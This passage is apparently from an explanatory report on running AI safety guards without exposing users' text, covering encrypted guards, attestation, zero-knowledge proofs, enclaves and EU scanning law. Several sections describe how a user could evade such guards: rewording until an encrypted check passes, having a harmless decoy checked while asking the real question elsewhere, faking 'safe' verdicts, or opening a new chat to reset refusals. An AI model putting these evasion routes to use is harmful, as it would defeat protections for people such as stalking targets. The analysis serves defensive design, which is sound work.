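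Cerium's 43 seconds is about 1,100 times as long as the 39 milliseconds quoted earlier for checking a readable request, and Themis's 366 seconds is about 9,400 times as long. A real guard would probably take longer, because its prompt also includes the safety policy. Min and colleagues allow 2,048 tokens for the prompt and instructions together. But the policy isn't private, and Fan and colleagues describe a recent system that saves time by encrypting only the private part of an input.

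An encrypted probe would avoid most of this overhead, since it needs no bootstrapping until the final comparison, but none of these papers reports a running time for one. JBShield's 5 GiB of extra memory suggests that such a classifier adds little overhead once the activations are available. In HE-Guardrail, however, the server must first compute them by running the whole chatbot under encryption.

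A delay of several minutes rules out checking every reply before the user sees it. It might be acceptable for a less urgent check, such as a nightly review of whether someone's conversations show growing distress. For the girl with pills in front of her, a small guard on the phone would respond within seconds, and the few points of accuracy the large guard might add hardly justify the wait.

### A verdict the company never learns

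In HE-Guardrail, the gate g is as secret as the prompt. If the man asks when Laura Finch is home alone, the server may send him a refusal, but nobody at the company would know, so they couldn't warn her, suspend his account or pass the case to the police. If a court ordered the company to hand over its records, the court would receive only ciphertext.

He can also keep rewording his question until one version passes, because only he sees the refusals. When a guard blocks a readable request, the company can count the refusals and slow down or ban the account. With encrypted requests, it can limit only the total number he sends. Encrypted computing is currently slow enough that it would restrict him too, but faster systems would weaken that limit.

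The company can't correct the guard's mistakes either. Developers normally improve a guard by studying the harmful requests it missed and the harmless ones it blocked. With encrypted traffic they would see neither, so a new jailbreak could work for months before a user reported it. Min and colleagues point out that human review, the usual fallback for readable conversations, is also unavailable. The lack of human review matters most for multi-turn attacks, where the intent emerges gradually and all three guards let nearly everything through.

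Routing also becomes difficult. ChatGPT's router sends messages that show signs of acute distress to a more capable model, but a server that can't see the verdict can't choose where to send a message. It would have to run both models on every request and combine their answers with the gate.

With a hidden verdict, the girl's phone could still show her where to find help without the company learning that she needed it. The fixed reply R doesn't have to be a refusal and could be a message with a crisis line's number. With a separate gate for each type of harm, the server could return different messages for self-harm, abuse and violence, but each additional gate would require another encrypted comparison.

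Jayashankar and colleagues note that encryption doesn't hide the size of the input, the number of tokens in the reply or the choice of model from the server. Min and colleagues conceal the input's size by padding every prompt to the same length. The server also sees when each request arrives, so a phone that sent requests for encrypted checks only after its local model had flagged something would reveal that there had been a flag.

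Encryption doesn't prove that the server ran the guard, either. The server could skip it and return an encrypted "safe", and the phone couldn't tell.

### Revealing only the verdict

A company might want to learn that a request was dangerous without learning what it said. HE-Guardrail doesn't offer this, but the same arithmetic could. In the simplest design, the phone decrypts the verdict and reports it to the company, but someone could modify the app to report "safe" every time.

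The server could make lying harder by hiding the verdict in a number. For each request it would choose two secret random numbers, a and b, and return the encrypted value

t = g·a + (1 − g)·b

With a = 731 and b = 264, a safe request would decrypt to about 731 and a harmful one to about 264. The phone would send the decrypted number back to the server. The man's phone would get 264, so he would have to guess 731 to pass his request off as safe. If his phone sent nothing, the server could treat the request as unsafe. A real system would need longer numbers, and noise to mask any trace of a.

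The phone would also have to round the number before sending it. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that someone who sees the exact decrypted results of CKKS computations can sometimes work out the secret key.

This design assumes that the company runs the computation it claims to run, because the phone can't check what t measures. A dishonest company could replace the guard with a test for whether the message mentions a particular person or political party, and the phone would report the result without its owner knowing. A dishonest user could submit a harmless request for checking and send the real one to another model. The method is therefore most useful when the same ciphertext goes to both the guard and the chatbot that answers it.

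The server could use the same approach to detect repeated misuse without learning individual verdicts. It would add up 1 − g over a user's last 50 requests, compare the encrypted total with a limit such as five, and hide only the result of that comparison in t. Adding ciphertexts takes little compute, so most of the extra computation would be the one additional comparison.

Other designs don't rely on the phone to report. The company could split the decryption key with an independent organisation, such as a child-protection charity, so that decrypting anything would require both. They would agree to decrypt only verdicts. In multi-party computation, two servers could similarly combine their shares of the verdict and nothing else. Both designs again require that the parties don't collude, and the independent organisation would need a way to check that the ciphertext contains a verdict.

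Functional encryption gives the server a key that reveals the result of one particular calculation on a ciphertext. Practical versions can handle simple calculations such as a weighted sum, which is all a linear probe needs, but they can't run a large guard. Someone would also have to limit how many keys the company received, because with 4,096 different weighted sums it could solve for the entire vector.

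A verdict alone would still be a poor basis for action. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack like those in Min and colleagues' tests. Out of 100,000 requests, Llama Guard would flag about 61 of the 100 attacks and about 1,830 harmless requests, so about 3% of its flags would be correct. Staff who can read the text can sort the attacks from the false alarms, but staff who see only the word "unsafe" would have to ask the user to reveal the message before they could responsibly contact anyone.

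## Who has to trust the device, and can that trust be checked?

All these methods start with work on the user's phone, which the cloud can't observe. How much that matters depends on whom the safety check protects.

The check on the 15-year-old's message protects her. She gains nothing from a false summary, because a wrong verdict would stop the assistant from offering help. She might play down her distress if she fears the company will tell her mother, but she could do that in readable text too. The company therefore has little reason to require proof that her phone hasn't been tampered with. Someone else with access to the phone, such as an abusive parent who doesn't want her to get help, is more likely to tamper with it.

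The check on the man's request protects Laura Finch, but he controls the phone, and a correct verdict would deny him the answer he wants. An assistant will usually run the same check for both people, so a record marked "no concern" doesn't show which kind of user sent it.

### What the cloud takes on trust

| What the phone sends | What the cloud has to assume | What the cloud can notice |
|---|---|---|
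| Redacted text | The tool changed only private details | Text that contradicts itself |
| Summary or risk features | The local model wrote them from the whole request, and nobody edited them | Fields that conflict |
| Activations | Unmodified layers computed them from the request | Vectors that match no real text, if it tries to reconstruct the words |
| One short vector | The expected model made it from the request | A vector unlike any other |
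| Ciphertext | It encrypts the request in the expected form | The wrong size or format |
| Full text | The user means what he typed | Anything in the wording |

Checking the activations can conflict with privacy. A server could confirm that they came from real text by recovering that text, but then it would have read the message.

A user can lie in readable text too, but if the company's own model answers that text, the lie changes the answer. If the man asks when people in general are at home, he learns nothing about Laura Finch. With a reduced input, he could submit one request for the safety check and get an answer to another.

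*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) reports that researchers have studied and bypassed on-device safety models, including the one that blurs nude images in Google Messages. When a check protects people other than the user, a company should therefore treat the device's verdict as the user's claim unless it has further evidence.

### Asking the phone to vouch for its software

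Device attestation is a signed statement about the software on a phone. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity are services of this kind. The details differ, but a typical check has three steps:

1. The server sends the phone a new random number, so that the phone can't reuse an old statement.
2. Protected hardware in the phone, or the manufacturer's own service, signs a statement that identifies the app and includes the random number. The statement can also include a fingerprint of the summary that the app is about to send.
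3. The server checks the signature and confirms that the app is the genuine version.

A company could then reject summaries from modified apps, which would make cheating harder, but it would have to trust the phone's manufacturer. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) explains that secure hardware depends on everyone who makes, assembles and installs it, and that attestation generally relies on an authority such as the hardware's maker. Researchers have repeatedly found practical attacks on such hardware, and known techniques can't fully prevent some of them.

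Attestation can also exclude honest people whose phones are old or run an unofficial operating system. If the assistant refused to check messages from those phones, the girl could lose protection because of the phone she owns. A company could avoid this by requiring attestation only for checks that protect others, and acting on any sign of self-harm whether or not the phone passes attestation.

### Proving the computation

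A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data behind it. For a language model, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, write the claim as M(x) = y, which means that model M returns output y for input x. Their prover is a company that wants to keep its model secret. In a safety check, the phone would be the prover and would keep x secret. It would send a commitment c, a short code that fixes x without revealing it, and prove that

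there is an x for which Commit(x) = c and M(x) = y

Here M is the local model and y is the summary or risk record. Unlike attestation, the proof doesn't require the server to trust the phone's hardware.

Making these proofs is slow. Division and softmax take a lot of computation, as they do in homomorphic encryption, and the proof systems work only with whole numbers. Yoon and colleagues found that proving could take more than 1,200 times as long if the model wasn't first converted to a suitable whole-number format. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), softmax accounts for 56% to 64% of the proving time for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

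The table adds times from *ZKTorch* (2025) and *NanoZK* (2026). Its results for zkLLM, an earlier system, are taken from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *DiFR* (2025). The tests used different hardware and amounts of text, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Proof system | Source of the figure | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
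| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | ZKTorch | *ZKTorch* | 599 s |
| GPT-2 Small, 0.1 billion | NanoZK | *NanoZK* | About 14 minutes (projected) |
| Four models, 1 to 2 billion | zkLLMPoT | *zkLLMPoT* | 41 to 59 s for 512 tokens |
| Llama-2-7B | zkLLM | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 388 s |
| Llama-2-13B | zkLLM | *DiFR* | 803 s, plus 986 s for a commitment |
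| Largest model tested, 13 billion | zkLLMPoT | *zkLLMPoT* | 131 s for 512 tokens |

The models with 1 to 2 billion parameters are the closest in size to a phone's local model. Even the fastest of those proofs takes about 1,000 times as long as the 39 milliseconds that a cloud guard, as quoted earlier, needs to judge readable text. A phone would probably be much slower than the test machines. The zkLLMPoT system was designed to prove how a company trained a model, not to certify safety verdicts.

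If the local model always picks its most likely next token, one pass over the message and the finished summary can prove every choice, so a longer summary need not multiply the proving time.

Checking a proof is faster than making one, but the server still takes 2.36 seconds to check zkLLM's proof for the 7-billion-parameter model. That is about 60 times as long as the cloud guard takes to judge the readable text.

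Less computationally demanding methods check only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for a random sample of a model's layers. If a phone falsified one of 24 layers and the server checked four at random, the server would have a one in six chance of catching it. Over ten such requests, the chance of catching the phone at least once would be 84%.

Another method, from *Towards Verifiable AI*, takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the whole computation and 12 milliseconds to check the proof. But the proof for Llama-2-7B includes about 3 megabytes of activation values. If a phone sent these values, the server might be able to reconstruct some of the text the phone was meant to hide.

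### Why neither check reaches the real request

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs cover only what happens after someone has typed a request. Suppose the man types a made-up, harmless question about neighbours into the genuine app. The unmodified local model returns "no concern", and the phone attests to the app. The proof is valid because it shows that some input x produced the verdict, and the made-up question did produce it. He can then put his real question to another model on his laptop.

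A company can make this harder by ensuring that its assistant answers only the text it has checked. The shared ciphertext described earlier does this for encrypted requests. If a local model writes the answer, an attested app can pass the same text to that model and to the safety check. Neither method can stop a user from switching to a different assistant.

Encrypted messaging can link a report to a real event more reliably. *Private Hierarchical Governance for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which people can report abusive messages to moderators but can't report messages they never received. The platform carried the encrypted message, so it can check the report against that message. The recipient also has a reason to report honestly. A request to an assistant has no such recipient, and Laura Finch never learns that the man asked about her.

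### When the phone reports on its owner

The owner of the phone also has to trust the company's software. A local model that sends risk features could become a surveillance tool if the company, or a government with power over it, changed what the model looks for. An update could add "plans to attend a protest" to a list that includes "self-harm" and "stalking", and the owner might see no difference. The records are so small that a company could cheaply keep one for every message a person writes.

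Attestation can make this worse. It stops the man from altering the software, but it also stops an honest owner from removing a reporting feature and still using the service. Publishing the model and the list of risk features would let outsiders inspect them, but it would also help people evade the safety check.

### Whether a risk label counts as the message

End-to-end encryption is meant to ensure that only the sender and recipients can read a message. Knodel and colleagues argue that this guarantee covers more than the message's words. Under the formal definition of secure encryption, someone who knows only the length of an encrypted message can't do noticeably better than chance at guessing any function of its content, such as its first letter or whether it contains a particular word.

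Knodel and colleagues therefore treat any non-trivial function of protected content as protected content, including a label such as "self-harm: yes". If a phone computed that label from an encrypted chat and sent it to the messaging company, the company would learn something the encryption was supposed to hide.

This argument doesn't apply when the girl or the man types directly to a cloud assistant, because Knodel and colleagues don't count the assistant's provider as a third party to that request. It would apply if the girl sent the same words to a friend on WhatsApp and an assistant on either phone read the chat and told the company about a risk.

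They recommend processing such content on the device where possible. If a cloud model processes it, no third party should be able to see or use the content, and the system should use it only to fulfil that user's requests. A local check that shows the girl a crisis line and reports nothing would meet these conditions, but a report to the company about her state of mind would not.

The main difficulty is that the definition treats revealing one bit the same as revealing the whole message. Knodel and colleagues acknowledge that no major encrypted app meets the strictest standard, since link previews, for example, can reveal a little content to outsiders. They still count Signal as end-to-end encrypted in current practice, but they don't extend this exception to AI assistants, which may process far more content.

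The amount of data disclosed isn't a good measure of the harm. A supporter of risk reports could argue that a rare, optional flag reveals less than a link preview, but a flag such as "minor at risk of suicide" can be more sensitive than a web address. The definition is more useful for deciding whether a company may advertise end-to-end encryption than for deciding whether preventing a death could justify a disclosure.

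### The dispute over scanning on devices

The same conflict has arisen over child sexual abuse. In client-side scanning, software on a phone checks content before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. The simplest version compares a fingerprint of each image with those of verified abuse images. More ambitious versions use AI to look for new abuse images or for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them.

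Supporters argue that detection helps to find and rescue victims. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) also lists investigating offenders and limiting the spread of abuse images among the EU's official reasons. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, considers matching known images effective and privacy-preserving. A correct match reveals only that someone has a known abuse image.

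Because the abuse is so widespread, the foundation also opposes limiting detection to individual suspects. Perhaps the strongest argument for scanning is that police can't obtain a warrant for an abuser whom nobody suspects. If encryption prevents the company from examining images on its servers, the phone may be the only place where software can automatically find images of abuse.

Critics argue that client-side scanning defeats the purpose of encryption even if the encryption remains intact. According to the same article, a group of security researchers argued in 2021 that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. In an open letter covered in TechRadar's *Chat Control*, more than 600 scientists compare the scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes.

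The scientists also dispute the technology's reliability. They argue that people can easily evade image fingerprints, that false matches could lead to accusations against innocent people, and that nobody can currently detect new images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. The foundation's technology chief has dismissed such objections as misconceptions.

The case for scanning is strongest for known images, because software can compare them with a verified collection. No such collection exists for messages about self-harm or stalking. A safety model has to interpret those messages, so its task is closer to grooming detection, where the objection about errors is much stronger. Victims also need confidential communication, which the EU regulation itself describes as necessary for secure contact between an abused child and a trusted adult.

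### EU law in December 2026

A temporary EU law allows messaging and webmail companies to voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse. The previous version expired on 3 April 2026 because the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, couldn't agree on an extension. In July they adopted a replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which applies until 3 April 2028.

The new regulation excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to exclude scanning on a phone before encryption. France accepted the text but objected, in a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), that the wording was very broad.

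For unencrypted text, the regulation permits tools that detect patterns pointing to possible abuse but not tools that can deduce the substance of a message. Grooming detection must rely on risk factors such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. A short list of risk features seems closer to this rule than a written summary, but a person must confirm suspected grooming before the company reports it to the police, and a reviewer could hardly do that from the list alone.

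The regulation covers only child sexual abuse, so it doesn't authorise companies to scan private messages for self-harm or stalking. It applies to communication between people, so it probably doesn't cover a request typed to an AI assistant.

Negotiators have not yet agreed on a permanent law. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. The Parliament wants searches limited to specific suspects and approved by a judge, while the Council and Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the sixth round of talks, in late September, ended without agreement on private chats.

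The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages, but that agreement now looks less secure. The German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, citing a document leaked on 1 December, that Ireland has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Ireland chairs the Council's meetings. The German Bar Association warns that the change could permit client-side scanning. As of 2 December, the next talks were due on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary regulation and its exclusion of encrypted messages will remain in force until April 2028.

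## When should the full text be sent after all?

A device should send the full text when reducing it would remove the details that reveal the danger, provided the text can go to an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that the server's operator can't access. The safety model in the enclave receives every word, so its verdict should be the same as on an ordinary server. But users have to trust the hardware and the companies that make and operate it.

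### How an enclave keeps its operator out

Most enclaves for AI are virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software on a larger one. The owner of the larger machine can normally read a virtual machine's memory. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper from Meta last updated in October 2026, explains how Meta's servers prevent this. An AMD processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the server never receives. An Nvidia H100 graphics processor runs the language model and exchanges data with the virtual machine over an encrypted connection. Meta's administrators cannot log in to the virtual machine while it is running.

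The phone also needs to know that it has reached a real enclave. Server attestation works like the device attestation in the previous section, except that the server has to convince the phone:

1. The phone sends a new random number.
2. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside.
3. The AMD chip signs a report containing a fingerprint of the software that the enclave started with. The report also covers the enclave's public key and the phone's random number.
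4. The phone checks the signature against an AMD key built into the app. It also checks that the software appears in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, and that Meta hasn't withdrawn it.
5. If every check succeeds, the phone encrypts the request so that only this enclave can read it.

An attacker who controlled one tampered server might still try to steer a particular person's requests to it. To make this harder, the phone authenticates with an anonymous token, and a relay run by Fastly hides the phone's network address. Meta's system then chooses an enclave without information about who sent the request.

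### What still gets out, and what could go wrong

Meta's engineers can export approved log lines, numeric counters and general readings of processor load. The company can also see when encrypted traffic arrives and roughly how much there is. Consultants at NCC Group reviewed the system for Meta and concluded in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) that any practical design carries some risk from such traffic analysis. In a safety check, for example, an observer might recognise a standard crisis message by its length unless the enclave pads its replies.

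Web searches reveal more. When the assistant needs current information, a model in the enclave writes a search query and sends it to Meta as readable text, and Meta forwards it to a search engine. Meta doesn't link the query to the user's identity, and users can turn searching off. Meta also allows at most five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters. The 15-year-old's entire message is 99 characters, so a badly written query could contain all of it.

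The hardware has weaknesses too. AMD's protection doesn't cover some side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from indirect signs such as how a program uses shared memory. The H100's own memory and the direct links between H100s are unencrypted, although Meta argues that both are hard to tap.

Bakos Lang and colleagues found 21 problems in Meta's system, and Meta had fixed 16 of them by the end of the review. One of the fixed problems would have let an attacker keep using an old version of the software with known security holes. Another would have let Meta undermine users' privacy by sending them false key settings. The consultants also note that the AMD and Nvidia technologies are fairly new and have "imperfect track records". Redaction tends to leak individual details, but someone who broke into an enclave could read whole messages for as long as the attack lasted.

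Running a guard in an enclave probably doesn't slow it much. The graphics processor computes on unencrypted data in its own memory, so most of the extra work is encrypting what passes between the chips, and a text message gives them little to encrypt. However, neither Meta's paper nor Google's, both described below, gives a measured slowdown. Agyemang and colleagues put the delay from attestation at under 100 milliseconds, but they didn't run a model in an enclave.

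An enclave that stores nothing between requests also needs more computing time. With Meta's enclave, the phone has to resend the whole conversation with every new message, and the model has to process it again. This adds the most work for safety models that judge long conversations.

### Three companies' systems

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a system in which the phone encrypts each request for a small group of servers, which delete the data once they have replied. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the system's 2026 extension to Google's data centres, where Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system for its Gemini models.

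| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chips | Apple's own, and now also Nvidia and Intel | AMD and Google's own | AMD and Nvidia |
| What outsiders can check | All server software, which Apple promises to publish | Fingerprints of the programs, and an outside audit | Programs, for approved researchers, but not models or system prompts |
| What the company can see | Request metadata without the user's identity, approved logs and metrics | Anonymous statistics | Approved logs and metrics, web search queries |
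| Safety checks inside the enclave | Not mentioned | Not described | A guard model checks message summaries |

Google's system requires more trust in the company than the other two do. A Google service compares each server with internal reference values and gives a secret key to the servers it approves. The phone then checks that the server holds this key. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

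Apple's two posts don't discuss safety checks. Apple promises to use the data only to fulfil the user's request. A check inside the enclave could therefore refuse to help the man find out when Laura Finch is alone, but sending a report to Apple's staff would break the promise. *Private AI Compute*, Google's announcement of its system, says only that the new protection comes in addition to Google's "existing AI safeguards".

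Meta gives the most detail. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe a guard model that runs in its own enclave and checks whether readable summaries of WhatsApp messages meet Meta's standards. Meta says it hides how much data passes to and from any classifier, because its staff might otherwise infer the verdict.

Meta now uses the same technology for whole conversations with its assistant. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat in May 2026 and says that nobody else, including Meta, can read these chats. Good Morning America reported that Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters the chatbot will steer users towards helpful information, then refuse to answer, and eventually stop responding. Since the enclave stores nothing, it presumably counts earlier refusals from the conversation the phone sends, so the man might be able to start again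 by opening a new chat.

Nobody at Meta can review a bad answer either. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, supports keeping such chats private but sees a risk that no one will be accountable for what the AI tells people, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*.

An enclave could be programmed to release only a verdict, which is much harder to arrange with homomorphic encryption. Researchers could check the published programs for this restriction, but they would also need the guard model itself to find out what it flags. Meta keeps the models in its enclaves private, but it publishes the weights of a scam detector that runs entirely on users' devices so that researchers can confirm it looks only for scams.

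### The techniques side by side

The table compares enclaves with the methods in earlier sections. "Server" means the company that operates the cloud model.

| Technique | What the server learns | Effect on the verdict | Added cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model only | Nothing | A small guard's accuracy, sometimes as good as a large one's | Work on the phone | In use |
| Redaction | Everything except the details removed | Small loss on hate speech, untested on most harms | Under 30 ms | In use |
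| Rewording or summary | The gist, and often more | Loses whatever the local model leaves out | One to several seconds | Prototypes |
| Risk features | A few labels | Depends on the local model | About a second | In use for scam websites |
| Split inference | Nearly all the text, if it tries | None if the phone sends unaltered activations | Large uploads | Research |
| One short vector | The subject, and sometimes the wording | Moderate loss on short texts, severe on long ones | Small upload | Guards exist, but not for private use |
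| Homomorphic encryption | Size and timing | Almost none | 43 seconds to several minutes for a large model | Research |
| Enclave | Size, timing and approved logs, if the hardware is secure | None expected | Attestation, and a slowdown that is probably small | In use |
| Ordinary full text | Everything | None | None | Standard |

Enclaves and homomorphic encryption both hide the text without changing the verdict, but only enclaves are fast enough to run a check before every reply. Where no enclave is available, the choice is mostly between a local guard and redaction.

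### A rule based on leaks

Agyemang and colleagues propose choosing a method by the highest exact (word-for-word) leak rate that the user will accept:

| Acceptable leak rate | What the device does |
|---|---|
| Zero | Answers what it can locally, and sends the rest to an enclave or refuses |
| Up to 5% | Answers what it can locally, and redacts and rephrases the rest |
| Up to 25% | Redacts every request and sends it |

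If speed matters most, they recommend redaction without rephrasing.

A 3-billion-parameter model labels each request as trivial or complex to determine what stays local. The share kept on the device was 94% for simple prose with personal details, 75% for files with secrets, 54% for prose that identified people indirectly and 38% for company code. The 94% would probably be lower for real messages, because the researchers generated that prose from 18 simple templates. They didn't measure how good the local answers were.

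Their own table shows that the 5% option leaks 43.6% of indirect identifying descriptions, such as the earlier one of Acme Corp's CFO, when partial copies are counted. This contradicts their claim that it leaks at most 0.5%, which is true only of descriptions copied word for word. The higher rate is close to what we would expect, since 46% of those prompts still go to the cloud, and redaction and rephrasing hid almost nobody's identity in their small test. The option also misses its 5% target on company code, where 12.3% of sensitive items leaked word for word.

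The rule would need changes for a safety check because the router estimates how hard a request is to answer rather than how hard it is to judge. The girl's message is short and plainly worded, so the router might classify it as trivial and leave it with the weaker guard. A leak limit also doesn't restrict missed cases, so a safety version would need a second limit on the share of dangerous requests the device may miss.

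### Predicting when redaction will spoil the verdict

Before it sends redacted text, a phone might be able to detect that the redaction would hurt the cloud model's performance. Carpentier, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, tried this for summaries of text altered with differentially private noise. A small local model summarises both the original and the altered text. A predictor then estimates, from measures of similarity between the texts and summaries, how well a large cloud model would summarise the altered version. If the estimate is too low, the device can use less noise or let the small model write the summary.

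Predicting how noise would affect each text avoided wasting computation on up to 12% of prompts, compared with relying on the noise setting alone. The setting was a poor guide because the same amount of noise could ruin one text and barely affect another. With a prediction, the user also doesn't have to send several noisy versions of the same text, which the server could average to reduce the noise.

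A safety version could run the local guard on the full request x and the reduced input r(x). If g is the guard's risk score, from 0 to 1, the phone would calculate

shift = |g(x) − g(r(x))|

Suppose the girl's message scores 0.9 in full but 0.5 after a tool removes her age and the word "tomorrow". The drop of 0.4 shows that the tool removed something important. The phone could add "under 18" and "within a day" to the redacted text, or send the original to an enclave.

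This would fail when the local guard misclassifies the original. If it scores an indirect message at 0.1 both before and after redaction, the shift is zero, although a larger model might have detected the danger in the full text. The phone most needs the larger model for these messages.

The phone could catch some of these cases with a simple rule: treat a message as uncertain if redaction removed an age, a time, a dose or a relationship. The redaction tool already identifies the kinds of detail it removes. The rule would send more harmless messages to the enclave, but it wouldn't depend on the local guard's output.

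### Three policies for 10,000 requests

An example shows how the choice of policy affects the results. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests come from people at risk and that the checks perform as follows:

| Check | At-risk requests caught, out of 100 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Local guard | 80 | 0.5 s |
| Cloud guard, redacted text | 84 | 0.2 s |
| Cloud guard, full text on an ordinary server | 90 | 0.2 s |
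| Cloud guard, full text in an enclave | 90 | 0.3 s |

Under the "redact, then escalate" policy, the cloud guard first judges the redacted text. If it is uncertain, the phone sends the full text to an ordinary server. Suppose the guard is uncertain about 1,000 requests, 40 of them from people at risk. The full-text check catches 90% of those 40, or 36, and misses four. Of the other 60 at-risk requests, the guard catches 52 and misses eight. The average delay is 0.2 + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.22 seconds.

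| Policy | Missed cases | Full texts the company can read | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | 20 | 0 | 0.5 s |
| Redact, then escalate | 12 | 1,000 | 0.22 s |
| Full text to an enclave | 10 | 0 if the enclave is secure | 0.3 s |

Under the escalation policy, the company also receives redacted versions of all 10,000 requests. The 1,000 full texts are more sensitive than average, since 4% come from people at risk, compared with 1% overall.

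On these figures, the enclave is the best choice if it is secure. It would expose more full texts than escalation only if it failed for more than one request in ten. But one break-in could expose thousands of messages at once, and some users may fear that more than a steady, predictable loss of privacy. The phone could limit the damage by sending only the 1,000 uncertain requests to the enclave. That would still miss 12 cases, but the company couldn't read any full texts unless the enclave failed.

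The value of sending anything depends on how much better the large guard is. The number of texts the phones send for each additional case caught is

1 ÷ (share of requests at risk × gain in recall)

If 1% of requests come from people at risk, and the enclave catches 90 of every 100 such requests while the local guard catches 80, the phones send 1,000 full texts to the enclave for each additional person identified. If the local guard caught 88, the number would rise to 5,000. If it caught 80 but only one request in 1,000 came from someone at risk, the number would be 10,000.

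The example leaves out false alarms, which matter little if a flag only makes the phone show a helpline number but matter a lot if the flag alerts a parent or the police.

### Asking for permission

Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted messaging apps stay off until users turn them on. They argue that meaningful consent has to cover a clear and specific use, be easy to give or withdraw, and remain open to change. It may also have to come from other people in the conversation. Getting consent from other people is also a problem for a safety check, because neither Dana Whitcombe nor Laura Finch can agree to the upload of a message that names her.

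Meta says that only a user's action can share data with Private Processing. An automatic crisis check on people's WhatsApp chats would break that rule. Such a check is less of a problem when someone types a request to a cloud assistant, because they already expect the text to leave the phone. But they may not expect the company to be able to read it.

A user shouldn't be able to avoid a check that protects someone else by refusing consent. The man asking where a particular woman is or when she is alone has every reason to refuse. An assistant can respect his refusal by keeping his text on the phone, but it shouldn't then answer those questions.

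For self-harm, the best time to ask for consent is during setup. The assistant could explain that it will send the text to an enclave for a second check if a message suggests immediate danger, and could say whether anyone would learn the result. The user could then agree or refuse, and could change the setting later.

Asking for permission during a crisis is a poor choice. The girl with the pills in front of her would have to decide whether to send her full message before the check could begin. She might close the app for fear that someone will tell her mother. Anyone looking at her screen would also see that the phone had flagged her message as dangerous.

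If the user has never chosen a setting, the company must decide in advance what the phone does. When a message mentions both means at hand and a time within the next day, there is a strong case for sending it to an enclave without asking, provided only her phone receives the verdict. The case is much weaker for an ordinary server, where staff could read the message and the company might keep it. If she has refused uploads, the phone should respect that and rely on the local guard.

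Whatever she has chosen, the phone can show a crisis line without waiting for the cloud if the local guard detects any sign of danger, since showing the number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. The larger model can then help choose the assistant's next reply.
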